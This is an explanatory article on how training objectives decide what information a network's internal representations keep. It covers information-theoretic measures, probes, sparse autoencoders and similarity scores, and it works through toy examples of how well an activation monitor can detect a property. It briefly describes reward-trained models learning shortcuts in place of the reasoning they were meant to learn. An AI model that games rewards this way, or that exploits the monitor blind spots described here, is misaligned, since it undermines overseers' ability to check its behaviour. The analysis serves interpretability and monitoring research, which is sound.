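# How the training objective determines which information internal representations keep

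## Training objectives, representations and how their contents are measured

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the output of the previous layer. Engineers do not choose what each number represents. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve its score on a task, and the activations come to carry information about the input that helps with the task, perhaps along with information that does not. Interpretability researchers try to find out what information the activations carry.

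Much of that research studies one network at a time, so its findings may not hold for networks trained differently. For example, a simple classifier might be able to identify the speaker from the activations of a network that learned from unlabelled audio, but a network that learned to transcribe speech, where only the words count, might not keep that information. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) studies three versions of the speech model wav2vec2 that are well suited to testing this: the original, one tuned to recognise speech, and one tuned to identify speakers. An engineer faces the same problem when applying a safety monitor built for one model's activations to a model with a different training history.

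An *encoder* is the part of a network that turns an input into a *representation*, the vector of activations that the network computes for that input at a given layer. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, write the encoder as a distribution $p_\theta(z \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, $z$ is the representation, which may be partly random, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Another part of the network, the task head, turns $z$ into a prediction. The *training objective* is the quantity that training optimises. It combines a loss or reward, which is a rule for scoring what the network does, with a *target*, which is what the network has to predict or match. The distinction is useful because the same loss can be used with very different targets.

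### Four objectives

Large language models start out on a *next-token objective*. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a training example is simply a passage of text in which every position serves as an exercise. Given "the kettle began to", the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. For a passage of $K$ tokens,

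$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}),$$

where $x_{<k}$ is everything before position $k$. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one quarter for the right token costs 2 bits and a probability of one half costs 1. As *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, the probability of a whole passage is the product of these next-token probabilities, so a low loss means that the model finds the training text likely. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) remarks on how close this is to image classification: both use cross-entropy, the name for this logarithmic loss, and the vocabulary takes the place of the list of classes. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which often comes next, keeps the loss and changes the data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in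 *Sparsity Curse*, write it as the same sum over the tokens of a reference answer, given a prompt.

A *reconstruction objective* hides part of the input and has the network restore it. In the version that He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, designed for images, a training example is a photograph cut into 196 square patches, of which a random three quarters disappear. The encoder processes only the 49 patches that remain. A small decoder then receives their representations, together with placeholder vectors that mark the gaps, and outputs pixel values for the missing patches. The loss is the squared error on the set $M$ of hidden patches, and visible patches do not count:

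$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ is the true patch and $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's prediction. The share of hidden patches is high because neighbouring patches resemble each other, and a network missing only a few could fill them in by extending lines and textures. The language model BERT learned in a similar way from text with about 15 per cent of the tokens hidden, but its targets are words, which carry far more meaning than patches of pixels. He et al. also try a variant in which they subtract each patch's mean from its pixels and divide by the standard deviation. The loss is still squared error, but the network no longer gains anything by predicting the patch's overall brightness.

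With a *contrastive objective* the network never has to produce the missing content. It only has to pick it out of a line-up. The standard loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For speech, a training example is a stretch of recording, which the network condenses into a context vector $c$, plus $N$ candidate segments. One candidate, the positive $x^{+}$, really does follow a few steps later; the other $N-1$, the negatives, come at random from the data. A function $f$ scores how well each candidate fits the context, and

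$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{f(x^{+}, c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j, c)}\right].$$

The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the true candidate's share of the total score. This is cross-entropy again, for a classification problem whose classes are the $N$ candidates. The score is typically the exponential of an inner product between two representations, so training pulls the representations of a *positive pair* together and pushes the rest apart. With images, the positive pair is usually two altered copies of one photograph, each with its own random crop and colour shift. Such methods depend strongly on the choice of alterations, as He and colleagues note.

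Van den Oord and colleagues prove that the best possible score is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, the factor by which the context $c$ changes the probability of the candidate segment $x$. Suppose a segment consists of some content plus a detail that varies independently of both the content and the context. The detail's probability then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a network can ignore the detail without doing worse on the training objective.

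*Reward tuning* begins with a model that already works, usually one that has been through next-token training. A training example is a prompt with no model answer to imitate. The model writes an answer $y$ of its own, and a score $r(x,y)$ comes back from a person, from a reward model (a second network that imitates people's judgements) or from an automatic checker. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for the version with a checker. The rule in *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for mathematical reasoning, is about as plain as a reward can be: 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. Training maximises

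$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The term KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the tuned model makes them than the starting model did. It is zero when the two agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty acts on the probabilities of outputs. It puts no direct constraint on activations.

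*DAPO* drops the penalty on the ground that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise sets $\beta$ to zero. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists recipes with and without it. "Reward-tuned" models therefore differ in how strongly training keeps them near their starting point, but they share the form of the update. Leaving the penalty aside, Wu and colleagues give the gradient as the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The log-probability is the same one used in next-token training, but here the model generates the text, and the reward determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of each answer.

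### Information that is there and information that a reader can use

To ask what a representation keeps, one needs a measure of keeping. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For a property $Y$ of the input and a representation $Z$,

$$I(Y;Z) = \sum_{y,z} p(y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before observing $Z$, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If $Y$ indicates which of two equally frequent speakers is talking, then $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A representation that always identifies the speaker carries 1 bit about $Y$, and a representation independent of the speaker carries none.

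The *data processing inequality* says that computation cannot increase this quantity. If the second layer $Z_2$ depends on the input $X$ only through the first layer $Z_1$, then

$$I(Y;Z_2) \le I(Y;Z_1) \le I(Y;X).$$

This holds because anything that can be worked out from $Z_2$ can also be worked out from $Z_1$, by computing $Z_2$ first. Later layers can preserve or lose information about the input, but they cannot recover what has been lost. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, the inequality applies to a layer as a whole. The vector at a single token position can still gain information from one layer to the next, because the network moves information between positions.

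Almudévar and Ortega define two representations as agreeing about $Y$ when neither adds anything about $Y$ to what the other already provides. In terms of entropy, $H(Y \mid Z_1)$ and $H(Y \mid Z_2)$ both equal $H(Y \mid Z_1, Z_2)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains given both representations. They prove that representations that agree about $Y$ also agree about anything computed from $Y$ alone. For example, two speech networks that agree about the exact words must also agree about how many words there were. But they need not agree about facts outside $Y$. Both networks might keep all the words while only one keeps the speaker's voice. Only agreement about the whole input guarantees agreement about every fact in it, and success at a shared task does not establish agreement about the whole input.

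Van den Oord and colleagues showed that $\log N - \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between context and positive sample. Training with InfoNCE therefore maximises this bound rather than the mutual information itself. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the bound cannot reach the true value with any finite number of candidates. If the true value is 2 bits, the estimate can be at most about 1.19 bits with four candidates and about 1.93 bits with sixty-four. A low contrastive loss is therefore poor evidence about the total amount of information in a representation.

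A deeper difficulty is that mutual information assumes a reader of unlimited power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the trouble with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could break the code. Any realistic reader finds the first useless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define *usable information*, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, as

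$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = L_{\varnothing} - L_{Z}, \qquad L_{Z} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(Y \mid Z)\big].$$

Here $f(Y \mid Z)$ is the probability that a predictor $f$ assigns to the true value of $Y$ given $Z$. $L_{Z}$ is the lowest average log loss that any permitted predictor can achieve given $Z$, and $L_{\varnothing}$ is the lowest achievable with no input. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

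Usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The pair $(a,b)$ determines $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the logistic regression on $a$ and $b$ with the lowest expected loss assigns probability one half to each outcome for every input, so the linearly usable information is zero. If a hidden layer adds the product $ab$, a linear classifier can predict $Y$ with a loss arbitrarily close to zero, because $Y = a + b - 2ab$. The usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. A layer can also make information harder for a linear classifier to use without destroying any of it.

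Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use and creates no new information. They disagree only about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and does not hold for usable information, which processing can increase.

### The measuring tools and their limits

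A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's representations without changing the network. A linear probe's loss on fresh data estimates how much information about the property is linearly usable, so probing is the most direct test of whether the property is easy to read from the representations. A failed probe shows only that this kind of classifier, with this much training data, could not predict the property.

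High probe accuracy can also mislead, because the probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading out information the representation makes easily available. If a representation has lost nothing, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They therefore compare accuracy on the real task with accuracy on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and keep that tag wherever the word occurs. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy on real tags and 90 per cent on random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points,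 and its high accuracy on real tags would be weak evidence that the representation encodes grammar. Low selectivity leaves open whether the grammar is there, as the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reasonably questions the assumption that control accuracy reflects only the probe. The random labels depend on the word, so a probe can learn them more easily from representations that make the word easier to recognise. Selectivity therefore reflects properties of both the probe and the encoder, which complicates comparisons between encoders.

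Control tasks also do not solve two problems that Shen and colleagues raise. Probe accuracies for different properties are not on a common scale, so higher accuracy for speakers than for speech sounds would not show that the voice shapes the representation more. Properties are also correlated. Many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for grammar may be relying on word identity. Shen and colleagues reverse the probe, predicting the activations from a set of known features. They then leave out one feature at a time and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. This puts the features on a common scale and accounts for overlap among those in the set. The method is still correlational, and neither kind of probe can establish that the network uses the information it detects.

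*Sparse autoencoders* need no list of properties in advance, so they can find features that nobody thought to probe for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation $z$ as a long vector $h$ of non-negative feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $z$ from the few active features. In the basic version, training minimises $\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$, where $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt vector and $\lambda$ sets how strongly feature activity is penalised. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "text in French". These names are guesses based on the examples inspected. A missing feature is harder to interpret than one that is found, because the rebuilt vector is never perfect and the learned set of features, called a dictionary, depends on its size and on the data. The squared error also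 favours features that account for a lot of variance, so a faint but important fact may get no feature of its own. A dictionary is learned from one encoder's activations, and whether it works on another encoder has to be tested separately.

Similarity scores compare two networks without asking about any particular fact. Run the same $n$ inputs through both and stack the representations into matrices $A$ and $B$, one row per input, with each column shifted to mean zero. *Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, in its linear form is

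$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert A^{\top}B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A \rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain, when pairs of inputs with a large inner product in one network also have a large inner product in the other. Rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching it along one direction does not, although a linear probe could undo the stretch at once. Two networks can therefore differ in CKA and hold the same linearly readable facts.

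The opposite error, a high score despite lost information, is more dangerous for anyone looking for a specific fact. If a representation has two uncorrelated directions, with variances 10 and 1, and we delete the one with the smaller variance, the CKA between the original and the result is $100/(\sqrt{101}\times 10)$, or about 0.995. If the speaker's identity lay wholly along the deleted direction, it would be completely lost even though the score is close to its maximum of 1.

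*Neighbour overlap* looks at local arrangement instead. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other inputs in each network, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and average the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If the networks share four of every ten neighbours, the score is 0.4. The score depends only on the order of distances, so two networks can have identical neighbours and still differ in how far apart they place the inputs. Both scores generally stay above zero even for unrelated networks, so Gröger and colleagues correct them for chance. Neither score shows which facts the representations contain. A high value makes it more plausible that a finding about one network carries over to the other, but a probe is still needed to check.

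### Three answers

Researchers disagree about how much the training objective determines what a representation keeps. One view is that the objective selects this information. Information bottleneck theory expresses this as a trade-off between keeping little information about the input and keeping much about the target. In line with this view, van den Oord and colleagues suggest that features good for transcribing speech may be less suited to identifying speakers. A second view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, discussed by Gröger and colleagues, is that networks with different objectives develop similar representations as they grow, because they all end up modelling the same world. A third view is that the form of the loss matters less than the targets, the data and the training procedure. On this view, whether a network keeps information about a speaker's voice would depend on which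 recordings it was trained on and what it had to predict from them.

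## The case that the objective selects what is kept

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) argues that compression has no clear goal until someone names a second variable that the compressed version should be informative about. For speech recognition this variable is the transcript, and for speaker identification it is the speaker's identity. In rate distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, the engineer instead chooses a distortion function, which sets a penalty for each way the compressed version can differ from the original. Tishby and colleagues object that choosing this function arbitrarily already means choosing features arbitrarily.

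*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) treated a neural network's training target as the second variable and described the goal of deep learning as a trade-off between compressing the input and predicting the output. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. They argue that these models learn by keeping only the information in the training data that is relevant to their objectives. If they are right, anyone who knows the target can predict much of what a probe will find.

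### Sufficient and minimal representations

A representation $Z$ of an input $X$ is *sufficient* for a target $Y$ if $I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X)$. The data processing inequality rules out a higher value, so a sufficient representation keeps everything in the input that helps predict the target. It is also *minimal* if no other sufficient representation has a lower $I(X;Z)$, which means it keeps nothing else.

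For example, suppose the input consists of three independent fair bits, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and the target reveals $A$ and $B$ but is independent of $C$. A full copy of the input is sufficient. The pair $(A,B)$ is also sufficient, and it is minimal, keeping only 2 of the 3 bits. $A$ alone is not sufficient. A monitor added later could read $B$ from the minimal representation with 100 per cent accuracy.

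Real inputs are less tidy. Hardly any two of them support exactly the same prediction, so a strictly sufficient representation may have to keep almost everything. Both *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) and the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) present the information bottleneck as a way to relax the requirement. The encoder may give up some information about the target if that saves enough information about the input. Formally, it minimises

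$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $\beta$ is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the target is worth.

At $\beta = 0$ the objective gives no weight to information about the target, so the best encoder maps every input to a single point. This encoder remains optimal up to $\beta = 1$ because $I(Y;Z)$ can never exceed $I(X;Z)$, so the reward for information about the target never outweighs the penalty for information about the input. As $\beta$ grows, the objective penalizes each lost bit about the target more heavily, and in the limit the encoder keeps all of them. At any finite $\beta$, detail with no bearing on $Y$ still worsens the score, although Tishby and colleagues describe the limit as arbitrarily detailed. In the toy case, where lower scores are better, a constant representation scores 0, the pair $(A,B)$ scores $2 - 2\beta$ and a full copy scores $3 - 2\beta$.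 Above $\beta = 1$ the pair is best, and the copy is one bit worse than the pair at every value of $\beta$.

### Why the best representation depends on the target

Tishby and colleagues find the best encoder by calculus. The unknowns are the probabilities $p(z \mid x)$, which must sum to 1 for each input $x$. They determine how often each code $z$ occurs, $p(z)$, and also the best prediction of the target from $z$,

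$$p(y \mid z) = \frac{1}{p(z)} \sum_x p(y \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(x).$$

At the minimum, the derivative of the trade-off with respect to each $p(z \mid x)$ is zero once a multiplier takes care of the constraint on the sums. Dividing by $p(x)$ leaves

$$\log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{p(z)} - \beta \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y)} = \lambda(x),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is a constant for each input. The sum over $y$ splits in two:

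$$\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y)} = \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)\big).$$

The first part on the right does not involve $z$, so it can join the constant. Solving for $p(z \mid x)$, with natural logarithms, gives

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)}{N(x,\beta)} \exp\!\Big[-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)\big)\Big],$$

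where $N(x,\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. An input tends to go to codes that support nearly the same prediction of the target as the input itself does. The divergence KL plays the role of the distortion function, although nobody put it there by hand. The formula is not yet a recipe, because $p(y \mid z)$ on the right depends on the encoder on the left. Tishby and colleagues therefore compute solutions by cycling through the equations until the values settle.

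The input enters the right-hand side only through $p(y \mid x)$. Two inputs that give the same prediction of the target therefore get the same encoding, however else they differ. When the target reveals $A$ and $B$, the best encoder merges the inputs 110 and 111. If the target is $C$ instead, with the same inputs at the same frequencies, the best encoder has to separate 110 from 111 and can merge 110 with 000.

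### Next-token training and later text

For next-token training, the logarithmic loss itself creates the pressure towards sufficiency. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, shows this with a decomposition from earlier work by Silva and colleagues. Let $X$ be the text so far, $Y$ the next token, $Z$ the representation and $\hat p$ the prediction that the model makes from $Z$. The average loss in excess of the best achievable from the full text is

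$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,\hat p(y \mid z)\big) = I(X;Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid z)\,\|\,\hat p(y \mid z)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the information that the text adds about the next token once $Z$ is known. It is zero exactly when $Z$ is sufficient. The second is the error of the prediction head, and training the head better cannot reduce the first. Chedid gives the example of two equally common contexts, one followed by a certain token 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent of the time. If an encoder gives them the same representation, the best head assigns that token a probability of 50 per cent in both contexts, which raises the loss by about 0.53 bits per prediction. A head that assigns 60 per cent adds a further 0.03 bits. In the toy case, an encoder that drops $B$ raises the loss by a full bit.

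Sufficient representations can still be very short. Chedid describes repeated tosses of one coin that lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, with both kinds of coin equally likely at the start. Predicting the next toss requires only the number of heads minus the number of tails. After two heads and a tail, in any order, the probability of heads is 0.68. A model trained to predict such sequences therefore doesn't need to keep the order of the tosses.

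A model trained on natural text can discard far less. Because the loss covers every position and a transformer moves information between positions, keeping information that helps predict any later token lowers the network's total loss. The topic, the writer's mood and the language of a quotation all affect what comes next, so the more each one affects the text, the more information about it the network needs to reach a low loss. Like $C$, a fact that doesn't help predict later text can be discarded without raising the loss.

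The same reasoning applies to a reconstruction objective, where the target is the hidden part of the input. If training hides one of the three independent bits and shows the other two, the visible bits do not help predict the hidden one, so the minimal encoder keeps nothing. In photographs, the visible patches do help predict the hidden ones. When the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible values. The encoder then needs to keep only what determines that average, because information about how the values spread around it does not lower the loss.

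### Contrastive training and what positive pairs share

In contrastive training, the target is the other half of the positive pair. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, call the two halves views, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and call an encoder $f$ sufficient if $I(f(v_1);v_2) = I(v_1;v_2)$. Suppose the two views have the same $A$, but $B$ and $C$ are drawn independently for each. The views then share 1 bit, and $A$ alone is the minimal sufficient representation. The monitor looking for $B$ can only guess from this representation, with 50 per cent accuracy.

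Whoever designs the pairs therefore decides what a minimal encoder keeps. According to Tian and colleagues, the representation lacks information that a later task needs if the views share too little, and carries irrelevant detail that can make the task harder to learn if they share too much. They call the point in between the sweet spot, where the views share everything the task needs and nothing more. For a task label $y$ and an original input $x$, they prove that the best views minimise $I(v_1;v_2)$ subject to $I(v_1;y) = I(v_2;y) = I(x;y)$. In some of their image experiments, accuracy does rise and then fall as the views share less.

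The number of shared bits is not enough to identify good views. The monitor scores 50 per cent after training on pairs that share only $A$ and 100 per cent after training on pairs that share only $B$, although both kinds of pair share 1 bit. The theorem's constraint excludes pairs that share only $A$, because the second view in each pair contains nothing about the original $B$. But one can apply the constraint only after deciding that $B$ matters. The theorem also assumes that encoders are minimal.

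Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, manage without that premise. They suppose that each input comes from two groups of hidden variables: content $c$, which is always identical across a positive pair, and style $s$, which may change. The encoder $g$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

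where $x$ and $\tilde x$ form a positive pair. The first term pulls pairs together, and the entropy term spreads the representations out. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this form as the number of negatives grows.

They prove that any encoder that reaches the minimum outputs an invertible function of the content and nothing else. They first show that at the minimum the two members of a pair have the same representation. If the output depended on style anywhere, some changes of style would change it and break this equality, so it can depend only on content. The entropy term then rules out ignoring content too. Entropy is highest when the output is uniform, and a smooth function that turns the content into a uniform distribution of the same dimension has to be invertible. In the toy case, by the first step, $g(A,B,C)$ must equal $g(A,B',C')$ for every choice of the redrawn bits, so $g$ can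 depend only on $A$.

The theorem requires strong conditions. The hidden variables must be continuous, and a smooth, invertible process must turn them into inputs. Content must never change within a pair, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. The encoder's output must have exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables, and training must reach the global minimum with unlimited data. Suitable pairs are also hard to design in practice, as von Kügelgen and colleagues found when they tried to devise alterations to rendered images that would leave a chosen factor unchanged.

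Even when the theorem applies, a probe may still recover style. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, a nonlinear regression from the representation explained at least 98 per cent of the variance in content in every setting. It explained only 7 per cent of the variance in style when all the variables were independent and always free to change, but 80 per cent when style depended on content, because the representation still held the content that predicted style. Similarly, if $B$ agreed with $A$ nine times out of ten, a monitor that had only $A$ would get $B$ right 90 per cent of the time, but it would be relying on a correlation in the data and would fail on inputs where that correlation did not hold.

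A contrastive loss can select the same information as a predictive one. In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study robot controllers that choose actions from images and instructions. They write one bottleneck objective for contrastive training, in which each input is paired with the action an expert took, and another for predicting the action directly. With a suitable penalty, the two are the same objective with different weights. Both reward information about the action and penalise $I(Z;X \mid \text{action})$, the information in the representation $Z$ about the input $X$ that is unrelated to the action. This is consistent with the view that the objective selects what is kept, since people who hold that view count the target as part of the objective.

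### Reward and the best action

Let the reward be 1 if $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is

$$-\tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 - \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac34 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

The minimal representation that predicts this reward is the single value $A \text{ AND } B$. When this value is 1, $B$ must also be 1, so the monitor is always right. When it is 0, three combinations of $A$ and $B$ remain, and $B$ is 0 in two of them, so the monitor predicts 0 and is right two-thirds of the time. Its overall accuracy is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = 75$ per cent.

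| Objective | Minimal representation | Bits kept | Monitor's accuracy on $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token reveals $A$ and $B$ | $(A,B)$ | 2 | 100% |
| Positive pairs share only $A$ | $A$ | 1 | 50% |
| Reward is $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ AND $B$ | 0.81 | 75% |

The reward model keeps less information than the contrastive one, but more of it concerns $B$. The 75 per cent figure also makes the monitor look better than it is. If $B = 1$ is the dangerous case, the monitor never raises a false alarm but misses half of the dangerous inputs.

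Predicting a reward can require information that acting well does not. If the model receives a reward of $A \text{ AND } B$ whatever it does, every action is equally good, so choosing one requires no information. Suppose instead that acting gains 1 if both bits are 1 and loses 1 otherwise, while declining gains nothing. The best action then depends on $A \text{ AND } B$, and choosing it again requires 0.81 bits.

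Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, make this distinction precise for an agent moving through a series of states. A representation is $\pi^*$-sufficient if any two states it merges have the same best policy. It is $Q^*$-sufficient if any two states it merges have the same optimal value for every action, meaning the discounted future reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. $Q^*$-sufficiency implies $\pi^*$-sufficiency, which guarantees that the representation can express the best policy, but not that an agent using it can learn that policy.

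They then ask which objectives guarantee a sufficient representation when an engineer trains the encoder before introducing any reward. Writing $U_t$ for the action at time $t$, the candidates are:

- forward information, $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, U_t)$, for predicting the next state from the current state and action;
- state-only information, $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$, for predicting a later state without knowing the action;
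- inverse information, $I(U_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$, for working out which action led from one state to another.

Forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state, because it covers everything predictable about future states and therefore about future rewards. It also keeps much that any particular task will not need. State-only information is not sufficient in a world of four states and two equally likely actions, where two of the states lead to the same pair of next states but with the actions swapped. An encoder that merges those two states predicts the future as well as one that separates them, but an agent using the merged representation cannot tell which action leads to the reward and earns half of the best possible return.

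Inverse information fails because it lets the encoder omit whatever the agent does not control. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a traffic light. The colour of the light may not help infer the driver's action, so the encoder can drop it, and the car may then run the light. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward as well does not fix the objective, because two states can give the same immediate reward and still call for different actions.

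Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, consider language models rewarded only for a correct final answer. They divide a problem's relevant features into the reasoning it requires, $M$, and a shortcut, $S$, such as a telltale phrase. Suppose that in the training data the reward is independent of $M$ given $S$. Then some representation $Z$ predicts the reward well and satisfies $I(Z;M \mid S) = 0$, meaning that it holds no information about the reasoning beyond what the shortcut implies. If the independence is only approximate, $I(Z;M \mid S)$ is bounded by a small number.

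The toy case shows how this can happen if $B$ always equals $A$ in training. The reward then equals $A$, and a model that takes the shortcut of keeping only $A$ predicts it perfectly. On later inputs where the bits are independent, the model predicts the reward correctly 75 per cent of the time, and the monitor for $B$ is again right only 50 per cent of the time. A million more training inputs with $B = A$ would not change either figure. Chen and colleagues argue on these grounds for varied data over more data of the same kind, and for rewarding intermediate steps that the shortcut cannot produce.

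The theorem, "Reward-Induced Manifold Collapse", proves less than its name suggests. Any function of $S$ alone satisfies $I(Z;M \mid S) = 0$, so the equation follows directly from the choice of representation. The substantive claim is that training favors this representation over one that also keeps $M$, and this assumes that shortcuts are much easier to learn. Chen and colleagues report probing results that fit the claim, based on a single run of each of two language models.

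### Sufficiency without minimality

All the scores in the table assume a minimal representation, which the losses do not generally produce. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) points out that setting the representation equal to the input always satisfies the sufficiency condition. In the toy case, a network that copies $A$, $B$ and $C$ can predict both the next token and the reward perfectly, and a monitor attached to it would find $B$ every time.

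Chedid's decomposition shows why the next-token loss does not prevent a representation from also containing $C$. The excess loss has one term for missing information and one for the head's errors, and neither grows when $C is present. The bottleneck trade-off does have a term that penalizes extra information, $I(X;Z)$, but the next-token loss does not include it. The equivalence that Liu and colleagues prove has the same limitation, because both objectives it relates include an added penalty.

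Contrastive training is a partial exception. If $B$ differs within a positive pair and the representation includes $B$, the two representations differ, and the alignment term in von Kügelgen and colleagues' objective increases. The loss therefore penalises keeping $B$, but only in the output that it compares. Earlier layers may hold $B$ without increasing the loss, provided that a later layer removes it. The penalty also depends on comparing the two representations by a fixed measure such as distance, because a flexible scoring function could learn to ignore $B$.

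The table therefore gives lower limits for a network that has reached the lowest possible loss. After reward training, the best monitor could score anything from 75 to 100 per cent on $B$, and the objective alone does not determine where in that range. Rakelly and colleagues allow for this by defining an objective as sufficient only if every representation that maximises it is sufficient. In their four-state example, the full state maximises state-only information just as well as the representation that merges two states. Under their theorem, an encoder can lose what the agent needs, but it will not necessarily do so.

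### Hidden charges for irrelevant information

Defenders of the bottleneck view reply that real training does penalise irrelevant information, even though no such penalty appears in the loss, partly because capacity is limited. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) describes an encoder that cannot store the whole signal and so can keep only some features. If a representation in the toy case can take only four values, a next-token model needs all of them to encode $A$ and $B$. With eight values it has room for $C$ as well. Limited capacity therefore penalises irrelevant information only when the representation has no room to spare, and a modern network's representation consists of thousands of numbers.

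Noise makes capacity scarcer. Suppose every direction in the representation carries Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the signal variances across all directions can add up to at most 6. A direction with signal variance $P$ can carry at most $\tfrac12 \log_2(1+P)$ bits. Two directions that share the signal variance equally can carry 1 bit each, enough in principle for $A$ and $B$, but three can carry only 0.79 bits each. Storing $C$ now makes $A$ and $B$ less reliable, which raises the next-token loss. The size of this effect depends on the amount of noise, and most networks have little outside of techniques such as dropout, which switches off random activations during training.

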